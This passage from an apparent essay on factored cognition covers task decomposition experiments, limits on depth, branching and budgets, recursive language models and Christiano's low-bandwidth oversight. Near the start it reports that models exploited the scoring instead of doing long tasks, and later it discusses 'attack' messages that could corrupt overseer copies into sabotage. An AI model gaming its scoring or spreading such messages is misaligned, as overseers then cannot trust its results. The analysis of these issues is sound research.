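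METR's tasks suit tests of decomposition in one respect, because METR leaves out jobs that split trivially. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. Relay's players lacked that knowledge when they took over a stranger's program.

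The longest horizons may be overstated. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the job. Even if the horizons were reduced substantially to account for this, those of the best models would still be far above ten minutes on this kind of work. METR also warns that horizons differ greatly between fields, so a long horizon for software doesn't imply a long one for reading a film review.

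### Three ways to make a ten-minute worker

Choosing a model with a ten-minute horizon may not reliably limit the worker to ten-minute tasks, because the horizon is an average over very uneven performance. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A weaker model would probably be just as uneven at its own level, and could fail at some two-minute steps while solving some hour-long questions outright.

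A tree also needs much more reliable workers than a 50% horizon implies. Even 99% reliability would be too low for a large tree in which any error is fatal. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Small models may also be poor at the skills that decomposition adds, such as phrasing a subquestion or noticing that two answers contradict each other. When a tree of small models fails, it is unclear whether the pieces were too small or the models too weak. Small models are also not safe substitutes for human overseers. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges corrected their mistakes, but weaker AI models did not.

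Old models can also become unavailable. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some early ones would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools.

Capping a strong model's tokens limits how much work it can do without reducing its skill. The experimenter could use METR's method to find the cap that corresponds to ten minutes. Let h(c) be the model's 50% horizon when each worker may generate at most c tokens, including reasoning, answer and tool requests. The experimenter can measure h at several caps, using tasks that take people from one minute to two hours, and choose the c for which h(c) is ten minutes.

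Such a calibration would hold only for one model, one set of tools and one kind of task. Because the horizon is uneven, a single capped worker would still solve some hour-long questions. The experimenter can find these by giving each whole question to one worker under the cap before building any tree. A model trained to reason at length may also fail to adapt to a tight cap. It may use 900 of its 1,000 tokens exploring and then have to guess, whereas a person who knew the deadline would have worked differently.

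Giving the worker less text is easier to enforce and doesn't interrupt its reasoning, but it works only for tasks that are difficult because of the amount of material, such as a review, a contract or a large program. A two-sentence mathematical puzzle can take a mathematician a week, and limiting the prompt doesn't reduce that work.

Limiting the text a worker sees can also improve its performance, which experimenters can mistake for a benefit of decomposition. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. They separately tested whether the model could still copy out the facts and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens in context, Llama-3.1-8B copied them perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but its accuracy on the questions fell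 by 24.2%.

Distraction was not the whole cause. Accuracy also dropped when Du and colleagues used blank space as filler, and when they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. In the masked test, Llama's score on adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens, though its advertised limit was 128,000. Much of the decline in the main experiment had already happened by 7,000 tokens, so a model may accept far more context than it can use well.

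The effect varies a lot between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did the additions perfectly at every length tested, and Gemini even improved on school mathematics when blank space was added. Claude's reported scores for addition and coding are identical down to the decimal, which suggests a copying error and makes them harder to interpret. All these models are old by 2026 standards, so an experimenter should measure the effect on the model in use.

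Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts, then gave it a fresh prompt containing only those facts and the question. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays inserted, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to four points on an established long-document test. The method depends on the model finding the right facts, which Du and colleagues had deliberately made easy.

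The remedy is a tree with two nodes, and it works without making the reasoning any simpler. A larger tree may also beat one model that sees a whole book because each worker reads less. To separate this effect from the benefit of splitting the reasoning, an experimenter can pick out the relevant passages and give them to one worker in a short prompt. If this worker does as well as the tree, the tree helped by finding the passages, which may be valuable but is a much smaller achievement than splitting the reasoning.

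Using a smaller model is the weakest of the three options, because it changes the worker's skill as well as its budget. For reading tasks, the most direct control is a limit on how much text the worker can read, using material the model has not seen in training, with a token cap to stop long reasoning. For short, hard problems, only the token cap has an effect, and converting the cap to minutes requires calibration.

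### A relay with one model

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a Relay game in which every player is the same model. The model reasons for about 8,000 tokens, and then its context is cleared. The next stretch, or *chunk*, starts with the original question and about the last 4,000 tokens of the previous one. In practice, the first hundred tokens of the first chunk also stay with the question, since they may contain a plan. The process ends when the model finishes its answer or reaches a cap on the number of chunks.

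If C is the chunk size, m the length of the carried text and I the maximum number of chunks, the model can generate at most

C + (I − 1)(C − m)

tokens of reasoning. With C at 8,000, m at 4,000 and five chunks, the total is 24,000, although the model never has more than the question and 8,000 tokens in view. C is therefore a context limit and the whole expression a limit on total work, and the experimenter can change one without the other.

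At the handover, the program keeps the end of the text, and no summary is written. The model is trained by *reinforcement learning*, with rewards for correct final answers, and learns to put what its successor needs near the end of a chunk. Ought recommended a similar habit for Relay.

On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat the same model trained to think for 24,000 tokens without a break. A version allowed up to 96,000 tokens scored 49% on the 2024 competition, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. At the settings above, an average solution spanned about eight chunks, so the chunk limit usually constrained the model.

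The main motive for using chunks was to reduce computation. A standard model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of an unbroken chain of reasoning roughly quadruples the work. With chunks of fixed size, the work only doubles. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with an average of 94,000 thinking tokens on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, would take 27 months with unbroken chains and 7 months with chunks.

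Several existing models could also work in chunks before any special training, and smaller ones recovered most of their usual performance. Relay's results were very different. One likely reason is that each successor is a copy of its predecessor, so the half-finished reasoning it reads is in a familiar style. Another is the amount of text passed on. In ordinary English, 4,000 tokens are about 3,000 words, which would take a person 14 minutes to read at the pace of the film-review example, and Relay's players had only ten minutes for both reading and working.

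The result is some evidence that handovers between copies can work, but it is weak evidence for the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. Every chunk contains the whole question, so no worker has to solve a self-contained part without being told its purpose. The chain also has no branches, so the model never has to write a subquestion or combine answers from workers given different information.

In an alternative called InftyThink, the model writes a summary after each stretch of reasoning and carries it into the next. The original version trains the model on prepared examples, and *InftyThink+* (2026) adds reinforcement learning. A summary is easier for a person to check than the last 4,000 tokens of working, but it can omit a caveat, as a human worker's short report can.

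With either kind of handover, the program has to clear the model's *cache* as well as the visible text. The cache holds intermediate results that the model stores for each token as it reads. Results for later tokens depend on earlier ones, so if the program kept the cache for the last 4,000 tokens, traces of the deleted text would pass to the next worker in a form that nobody can read. Aghajohari and colleagues discard the cache at every boundary, and the model processes the carried text again from scratch.

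## Capping subquestions, depth and total work

A strict limit on each worker still leaves the size of the tree open. If every node may ask b subquestions and the tree has d levels, counting the top question as the first, a full tree has

1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

nodes, provided b is more than 1. (With one subquestion per node, the tree is a chain of d nodes.) The judges in Ought's 2019 experiments could ask at most six questions each. At that rate, three levels make 43 nodes, four make 259 and five make 1,555. Fifteen minutes at each of 1,555 nodes comes to about 389 hours, and 1,296 of those nodes are on the lowest level. By the same formula, cousin_it's ten-level HCH grows to over a billion people.

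Raising the depth cap by one usually adds more nodes than raising the branching cap by one. A seventh subquestion per node would increase the five-level tree from 1,555 nodes to 2,801, while a sixth level would increase it to 9,331.

### What each cap prevents

A branching cap prevents shallow enumeration, in which one worker asks a separate question about every possible answer. For Shlegeris's puzzle about cubes, a worker could ask a thousand others to test one cube each. This might find the answer, but nobody would have divided the problem in an interesting way. If each worker could ask at most ten subquestions, the first would have to hand out ranges of cubes, and it would take three levels of subquestions to reach a thousand individual cubes. Enumeration is still possible under the cap, but it takes more time and work.

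A depth cap prevents endless delegation. *LCM* (2026), a paper on a system for managing the context of AI agents, describes the extreme case, in which an agent hands its whole task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, the sub-agent does the same, and no agent does any work. HCH has the same problem if Hugh passes every question on unchanged.

The LCM system has no fixed depth cap. A sub-agent that wants to create another must declare which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will still do itself. *LCM* argues that delegation must then end, because each level reduces the caller's responsibility. But the declarations don't ensure this, since an agent could keep only "checking the result" for itself and delegate everything else, and its sub-agent could do the same. To guarantee that delegation ends, the program would have to measure the work in units it can count, such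 as pages left to read. A fixed depth cap is cruder but much easier to enforce.

A tree budget limits the total cost. Caps of six subquestions per question and five levels still allow a tree of up to 1,555 nodes, and an experimenter may only be able to pay for 100.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Six subquestions per node | One worker asking about every candidate separately | A chain that never ends |
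| Five levels | A question passed down forever | A thousand subquestions from one node |
| 100 nodes in total | Runaway cost | A chain of 100 nodes, or 99 subquestions under one |

### Passing a budget down the tree

No worker sees the whole tree, so the total work has to be tracked some other way. Ought describes a rule that does this locally. A worker who asks a subquestion sets the maximum amount of their own budget that the answer may use. The answer comes back with the amount it used, and the program deducts only that amount from the worker's budget. Christiano's program ALBA follows the same rule.

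Suppose the top node, or root, has 60 minutes. Its worker spends 10 minutes reading and dividing the question, then grants 20 minutes each to subquestions A and B.

| Event | Minutes the root can still spend |
|---|---|
| Start | 60 |
| The root's worker spends 10 | 50 |
| The root grants 20 to A | 30 |
| The root grants 20 to B | 10 |
| A answers after using 12 and returns 8 | 18 |
| B answers after using all 20 | 18 |

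The tree has used 42 minutes, and the root has 18 left to combine the answers or ask something else. A may have divided its 20 minutes among its own subquestions, but the root's worker doesn't need to know this because A's report covers everything below it.

The rule ensures that the tree never uses more than 60 minutes, but it doesn't limit any single worker, so the root's worker could keep the whole hour and answer alone. A total budget large enough for an interesting tree may therefore let one worker answer without asking any subquestions, unless the experimenter also sets a per-node budget of, say, ten minutes.

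Budgets passed down in this way also shrink quickly. If the root's worker spends 10 minutes of a 60-minute budget and splits the rest equally between two subquestions, each gets 25 minutes. If their workers also spend 10 minutes and split the rest, the four nodes below get 7.5 minutes each, which may be barely enough to understand the question and answer it. A full tree with two subquestions per node and 10 minutes of work at each node needs 70 minutes for three levels and 150 for four. In bounded-time HCH, by contrast, every copy gets a fresh allowance at any depth.

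The parent has to set the grant before knowing how hard the subquestion is. The child may run out of time just before finishing if the grant is too small, but a grant that is too large ties up minutes another branch could have used. The child may also take a generous grant as a sign that the question is big, as the judges in the jigsaw study did with long time limits.

Mosaic's participants never agreed on a rule for returning unused time, and the best rule depends partly on the order of the questions. If the root asks A and B at once, A's spare eight minutes come back too late to be included in B's original grant. If the root waits for A's answer before asking B, it can grant B 28 minutes and still keep ten, but the whole tree takes longer to finish. A's worker can't see whether B is struggling, so it seems sensible for workers to always return time they have no good use for. With language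 models, a program can count the tokens used and return the unused ones automatically.

### Scheduling and oracles

When several people share a tree, a scheduler has to decide who works where. Ought designed Mosaic's scheduler to spread work evenly across the top-level questions. In one session, the participants had five SAT questions, each with its own tree. Spreading people out keeps them busy, because only one person can work on a tree with a single question. But when each question takes at least an hour or two and the session lasts one hour, an even spread can leave all five unfinished.

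Ought wanted the question-answering system to eventually do its own scheduling, by answering questions such as which workspace to show a particular user next. Answering these questions takes work too, so an experimenter would have to count that work against the tree budget. Otherwise, a scheduler that understood the whole problem could do much of the planning that the limited workers are supposed to do.

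Even with good scheduling, a full tree may take too long. Ought's solution was to add *oracles*, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. Oracles answer the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about whether decomposition works, and leave the more interesting ones to the limited workers. For example, if everybody already agrees that a group could find a date in a passage piece by piece, having an oracle who has read the passage supply the date loses little evidence.

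Having oracles answer some subquestions can save the limited workers a lot of work. A tree with six subquestions per node and four levels has 259 nodes. If oracles answer five of the root's six subquestions, the limited workers handle only 44 nodes. If oracles also answer five of every six subquestions further down, the limited workers handle four nodes and the oracles handle 15. The experiment then follows one path through the tree, much as a debate does.

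However, a success with oracles shows only that limited workers can solve the question when given correct answers to the other branches. A real tree would have errors in those branches as well. Somebody also has to predict which branches are uninformative, and a subquestion that looks routine may be the hard one. Oracles also know what the answer is for, so they may include a helpful detail that a worker who saw only the subquestion would have left out. Capping the length of their answers would reduce this problem but not remove it.

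### The depth that a context limit requires

A depth cap can also be too low for the task. If the answer depends on all of a long text, the context limit sets a minimum number of levels.

If each worker can read 1,600 tokens and write 160, reading a book of 130,000 tokens takes 82 workers (130,000 / 1,600 = 81.25). Their summaries total 13,120 tokens. Each worker on the next level can read ten summaries, so that level needs nine workers. They write 1,440 tokens, which one worker can read. If workers can read only 800 tokens but still write 160, each can combine only five summaries, and the tree needs five levels instead of three.

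| Tokens a worker can read | Nodes on each level, from the bottom | Levels | Nodes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 82, 9, 1 | 3 | 92 |
| 800 | 163, 33, 7, 2, 1 | 5 | 206 |

In general, let N be the length of the text, r the number of tokens a worker can read, w the number a worker may write, and k the number of full-length answers that fit into r, which is r/w rounded down. The smallest possible number of levels is

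1 + ⌈log_k ⌈N/r⌉⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is 1, because workers may write more than half of what they can read, nobody can combine two full-length answers and the tree never narrows to a single node.

Halving the reading limit more than doubles the number of workers, but the total text they read rises only from 144,560 tokens to 162,800. The extra handovers matter more. A detail from the book has to pass through two handovers in the smaller tree and four in the larger. If each handover preserves the detail 95% of the time, the rate assumed earlier for caveats, its chance of reaching the top falls from 90% to 81%.

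The question and the rules also take up space. If they use 400 of the 1,600 tokens, only 1,200 remain for the text. Each worker can then combine seven summaries, so the tree needs four levels, with 109, 16, 3 and 1 nodes. A depth cap of three, calculated without allowing for this overhead, would make the task impossible.

This minimum applies only when the answer depends on the whole text. A worker who can search the book for a name may need to read just one page.

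### OpenAI's book summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built a tree of this kind with real books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used models from the GPT-3 family, which could take in only 2,048 tokens. The books averaged over 100,000 words, so no model could read a whole book at once.

A fixed program, not a worker, divided each book into pieces of about 600 tokens. The model summarised each piece in at most 128 tokens, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries in at most 192 tokens. Above that, it combined up to eight summaries at a time into one of at most 384 tokens. An average book had about 200 nodes on the lowest level and 20 on the next. The tree usually had four levels, which is consistent with dividing 200 by about ten and then 20 by eight.

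The pieces were much shorter than the context limit because the context also had to hold earlier summaries from the same level. Wu and colleagues added as many of these as would fit, so that a summary of chapter ten could follow on from chapter nine. The nodes were therefore not fully self-contained.

People trained the model by writing summaries for single nodes and choosing the better of two summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model was given, which for higher nodes was a set of other summaries. Getting the same training data without a tree would have cost over 50 times as much per example, because someone would have had to read the whole book each time. However, the limits on the human workers were looser than those on the model, because people often summarised the opening pieces of a book one after another and so remembered more of it than the model could see.

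For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than those written by people and often read like lists of events. Scores for whole books were also lower than for any of the separate steps, which would be consistent with errors building up from one step to the next.

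Some errors came directly from the context limit. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Even moving the boundaries between pieces changed the summaries considerably. Wu and colleagues also point out that a main theme of the book, such as a growing resentment between two characters, may appear only in details too small for any chapter summary.

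Recent models can take in about a million tokens, so most books now fit into one prompt. A tree may still help readers check a summary, since they can trace a doubtful statement to the passage it came from.

### A prompt that the model does not read

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model decides how to divide the text. A program stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, a short extract and instructions for opening parts of it. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other model calls. The program shows the model only a shortened version of anything the code prints and keeps the full results in variables. The process ends when the model marks an answer as final.

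Because the model writes its requests as code, a single loop can start a thousand sub-calls. A cap on branching would have to apply to the number of calls the code makes, not the number of requests the model writes.

Zhang and colleagues count recursion depth from zero. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls, which gives a two-level tree. At depths 2 and 3, the models it calls can have Python sessions and sub-calls of their own. In the GPT-5 tests, the cheaper GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls.

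The experiments used four tasks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large programs, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every line of a long list and compare the totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all pairs of users in such a list who meet some condition. The table gives scores out of 100.

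| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
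| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

On three of the four tasks, a single worker at depth 0 achieved most of the improvement over the model alone. The zeros for BrowseComp-Plus mean little, because its 6 to 11 million tokens don't fit into either model's context. Keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code was enough to raise GPT-5's score to 88. OOLONG is the best evidence for splitting the work, because it requires judging the meaning of every line, which a keyword search can't do. GPT-5 scored 36 on it without sub-calls and 56 with them.

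When depth increased beyond 1, GPT-5's average over the four tasks rose from about 67 to 71, while Qwen3-Coder's fell from about 43 to 41. The largest gains from depth 1 to depth 3 were Qwen3-Coder's 24 points on BrowseComp-Plus and GPT-5's 18 points on OOLONG-Pairs, though OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's lower average to mistakes in its code. When the models it calls also write code, they make the same kind of mistake and return failed results to the model that called them.

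The context limit gives little reason to expect gains from extra levels. Zhang and colleagues told the main model that each sub-call could handle about 500,000 characters, or roughly 125,000 tokens. At that size, 88 calls could read 11 million tokens, and one model could easily read their 88 short answers. Two levels are therefore enough to read the text, and a third helps only if some pieces are too difficult for a single call.

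The average cost was often moderate. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 at depth 1 cost an average of $0.99 per question, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for having GPT-5-mini read all the documents. On OOLONG, the average cost rose from $0.14 for GPT-5 alone to $0.43 at depth 1 and $1.10 at depth 2. The standard deviation at depth 2 was $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times the average.

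Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, it built a full list of pairs in its first step, started again several times with new sub-calls, then returned a wrong answer that ignored the stored list. A depth cap of 1 was in force throughout, but only a tree budget would have stopped the repetition.

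### Whether deeper trees helped in 2026

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this work with two other models and compared depths 1 and 2. The two tasks were OOLONG and S-NIAH, in which the model must find a single phrase or number hidden in a long text.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
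| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 never did better than depth 1. In one S-NIAH run at depth 2, DeepSeek listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics instead of using the text. An S-NIAH question took an average of 3.6 seconds with DeepSeek alone, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2, although depth 2 used fewer tokens (20,100) than depth 1 (25,200). A token budget would not have prevented the extra delay at depth 2, so a tree may need a time limit as well.

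These results are rough, because Wang ran each condition only once, on 20 questions. The 8.4-point drop for DeepSeek on OOLONG amounts to one or two questions. Without recursion, DeepSeek found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so at least part of its improvement at depth 1 may have come from formatting.

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) allowed at most four agents and one level of delegation in their main tests, to keep the number of agents from growing without limit. When they relaxed these caps, performance was best with a modest number of agents, and neither more agents nor deeper delegation consistently improved it.

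Yuan and colleagues argue that delegation should follow the structure of the task. They draw a task as a graph in which each step points to the later steps that need it, and look for *bridges*, single links whose removal would split the graph in two. If a task of 100 equal steps has a bridge in the middle, a single agent that keeps its full history rereads 4,950 steps in total. If two agents take 50 steps each, together they reread 2,450, plus at most 50 for the one result that crosses the bridge. On a real task, an agent has to guess where the bridges are before it takes the steps. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a single agent beat every form of delegation on command-line tasks and on writing whole code repositories. On everyday assistant tasks, delegation at predicted bridges raised the score from 62.25 to 74.36.

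*StateAct* (2026) compared one level of delegation with two deeper arrangements on 108 computer-use tasks. One level scored highest, but the agents never nested their delegation when they were allowed to, so *StateAct* does not attribute the differences to depth. An experimenter who varies a depth cap has to record the depth that the delegation trees reached.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a model that calls itself to a fixed number of levels can do no more than a model that keeps summarising its own work in one context of similar size. If the depth can grow with the problem, the recursive model can solve any problem that takes up to exponential time in the size of its context. This is close to Hubinger's result for weak HCH, and one of the proofs likewise uses questions about single steps and positions on a tape. Both results need extravagant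 resources, and here the depth may have to be exponential. Recursion also doesn't shorten the input that a call has to read. Because the theoretical advantage requires depth that grows with the problem, a gain from going two or three levels deep has to come from better use of the context.

The best results for deep trees come from models trained to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a crafting game in which making one item requires making others first. They capped the depth at 6 in training and 12 in testing, and limited how many steps each agent could take. The model solved harder tasks than those it was trained on and delegated up to ten levels deep.

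In some other experiments, Gandhi and colleagues also rewarded agents for the success of the subtasks they handed out. They used the proportion of subtasks that succeeded, not the number, so an agent could not increase its reward just by creating more. This kind of reward discourages pointless branching during training, but a program still has to enforce the caps.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to solve logic puzzles by recursive trial and error. It reached 64% on puzzles harder than its training examples, where guessing would give 50%. But its training data contained the search procedure, so the experiment, like Elkins's test of Affable, shows that a known method can be carried out in short steps. Gandhi and colleagues' model had to decide when to delegate, but the game's recipes already listed the parts each item needed.

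## How the size of the limit changes what decomposition must achieve

A tighter limit on each worker means more handovers, and every handover uses time that nobody spends on the task itself. A toy model shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that a task needs T minutes of real work, that each worker has b minutes, and that each worker loses o of those minutes to overhead. If the workers take turns, the task needs

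n = ⌈T / (b − o)⌉

of them, rounded up. The table takes a task with 30 minutes of real work and an overhead of 6 minutes per worker.

| Minutes per worker | Useful minutes per worker | Workers needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30 | 1 | 36 |
| 15 | 9 | 4 | 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 7 | 1 | 30 | 210 |
| 6 | 0 | Never finishes | – |

Cutting the limit from 15 minutes to 10 raises the total labour by a third, but cutting it from 10 to 7 more than doubles it. Clear notes also matter more under a tight limit. If they save every worker a minute, the 15-minute relay needs three workers instead of four, while the 7-minute relay needs 15 instead of 30.

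The model assumes that workers are equally able, that the work can stop and restart at any point, that handovers lose nothing, and that every worker has the same overhead. The last assumption is unlikely to hold if the notes grow. Suppose instead that each worker needs one minute more than the previous one to catch up. With 15 minutes each, four workers contribute 9, 8, 7 and 6 minutes, which is exactly enough. With 14 minutes each, five workers are enough. With 13 minutes each, the first seven workers contribute 28 minutes in total, and the eighth spends the whole turn reading. An experimenter who tried only 13 minutes might conclude that the task can't be divided, although one more minute per worker would have been enough.

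Rohin Shah's prediction about Relay fits this pattern. He expected a five-hour puzzle to take 1,500 ten-minute turns, which implies 12 seconds of useful work and 9 minutes 48 seconds of overhead per turn. With the same overhead, a 30-minute turn would include just over 20 minutes of useful work, so 15 players could finish the puzzle. Shah did not make this calculation, but it shows how someone could expect ten-minute turns to fail and still be fairly optimistic about 30-minute turns.

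### Two kinds of overseer

In the overhead model, a smaller limit only means that more workers are needed. However, a very small limit may also change the kind of thinking a worker can do. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (William Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two versions of the "overseer", Saunders's term for the person who handles each node in Christiano's scheme.

A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between fifteen minutes and a day, takes requests in ordinary language and reads as much of the material as time allows. The main requirement is that this person tries to be helpful. To illustrate the difficulty, Saunders asks whether someone who doesn't understand the subject of a mathematics textbook could solve one of its problems in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who don't understand it either, and who each have fifteen minutes with the book.

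A *low-bandwidth overseer* may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction applies to the original question and to every answer to a subquestion. Anything larger must be represented by a pointer.

Saunders had assumed high-bandwidth oversight when he judged whether the scheme could work, then concluded that Christiano mostly intended low-bandwidth oversight. He warns against combining reasons for optimism that apply to different versions of the scheme. High-bandwidth oversight feels plausible because it resembles ordinary delegation, but Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work. If high-bandwidth workers fail at a task, low-bandwidth workers will fail too. If high-bandwidth workers succeed, someone must still divide each of their fifteen-minute jobs into much smaller ones for low-bandwidth workers to do.

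### Why Christiano wanted a small set of inputs

Christiano wants the tighter limit for security. His *Universality and Security Amplification* starts from a group of well-meaning copies of one person who cooperate and help one another notice mistakes, behaviour he calls *corrigible*. A large group can probably cope if one copy goes wrong by chance, perhaps on one day in a million. But a particular message, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project, might corrupt every copy that reads it, so showing it to more copies would not help. Christiano calls such a message an *attack*. Saunders adds that one corrupted worker could pass the message on to others.

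Christiano hopes that the simplest attack is more complicated than any question the workers need to see. To make "complicated" precise, he imagines a person who picks questions at random by a mixture of methods, such as typing random characters or thinking of events in their life. If μ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q).

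A common question therefore counts as simple even if it is long. At most 10⁸ questions can each have a probability of at least one in 10⁸, since the probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰. He was unsure where in between the danger would start. Both numbers are guesses, but he supports the lower one by arguing that people could test it. Someone who thinks up a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so ten people could do the equivalent of 20 million to 2 billion random tests in a year. Even at the faster rate, covering 10³⁰ questions would take them 5 × 10²⁰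 years.

The security argument also requires workers to split each question into simpler subquestions. Christiano assumes that the person generates half of the random questions by picking another question and then one of its N subquestions. A subquestion is then certain to be simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the questions that could have led to that subquestion. With 16 subquestions per question, this share must be below 1/32, so each subquestion has to discard about five bits of information about its parent.

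A worker who sees only the subquestion "When did this happen?" can't tell whether the person asking it wants to know if an event helped cause the Great Depression or if it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires subtasks to be self-contained. Christiano's definition of complexity gives a numerical version of this requirement, although he was sure that the definition was not yet the right one.

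### How much text 10⁸ inputs allow

Saunders converted Christiano's range of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ into amounts of text and images. Most of his conversions are correct, apart from some rounding down, but the one for ordinary English is wrong.

| Kind of input | Saunders's range | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 to 24 | 6.6 to 24.9 |
| Random lowercase letters | 5 to 20 | 5.7 to 21.2 |
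| Words chosen freely from a list of 10,000 | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7.5 |
| Words of typical English | 10 to 38 | About 4 to 17 |

Distinguishing 10⁸ possibilities takes about 27 bits, and distinguishing 10³⁰ takes about 100. English text carries roughly one bit per character, by a common estimate, because a reader who knows the preceding text can guess most letters. The limits are therefore about 27 to 100 characters, or 4 to 17 words. Saunders's range of 10 to 38 words implies only 2.6 bits per word. A cruder estimate could plausibly give that figure per letter, so he may have mistaken a per-letter figure for a per-word one.

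The 400 characters that Ought suggested for each Mosaic workspace would allow about 2⁴⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰, different texts. So a limit that seemed tight to the people working under it was still far above the size that Christiano considered probably unsafe. The comparison is loose, because he ranked questions by probability, not length. A familiar sentence of 60 characters may be simpler by his measure than 15 random letters. A character cap alone therefore can't enforce low-bandwidth oversight. The experimenter also needs a list of permitted inputs or a program that refuses unusual ones.

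### What a tight limit buys and what it costs

If a worker can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, someone could record the response to each and replace the worker with the resulting table. At one minute per response, this would take about 1.7 million hours, or eight years for a team of 100. People could then check each response before the system used it.

Saunders argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could solve a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth human workers could. Under a looser limit, a person can improvise when a question is strange, but if the worker is effectively a lookup table, people must have worked out the method in advance.

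Saunders gives an example of how splitting a question can go wrong. Someone wants to know what a user would like the system to do, and splits this into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both subquestions look harmless, but answering the second means optimising for a description of the user that may be wrong, and nobody asks the user whether it is right. Christiano uses nearly the same example and agrees that the people involved would need to understand the danger. A high-bandwidth overseer might notice it while working, but with a low-bandwidth overseer, the rules for splitting questions have to exclude it beforehand.

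Saunders thinks that low-bandwidth oversight therefore no longer fits the description "AI learns to reason from humans", because people would first work out explicitly how to reason and the AI would learn from that. In its December 2018 update, Ought expected its own experiments to move in this direction, towards finer decompositions that look more like algorithms for reasoning with concepts.

In a critique that MIRI published, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's approach had many free variables and that he could see no consistent way to set them all so that the whole scheme worked. The size of the limit is a good candidate for such a variable. People argue that decomposition can solve hard problems and that it can resist attacks, but they often assume a day per worker for the first argument and a few words per worker for the second. A defender of the approach has to name a single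 size at which both arguments hold. Christiano also saw an alternative, which was to keep a high-bandwidth overseer and make the trained AI secure by other means.

### Skills that nobody can write down

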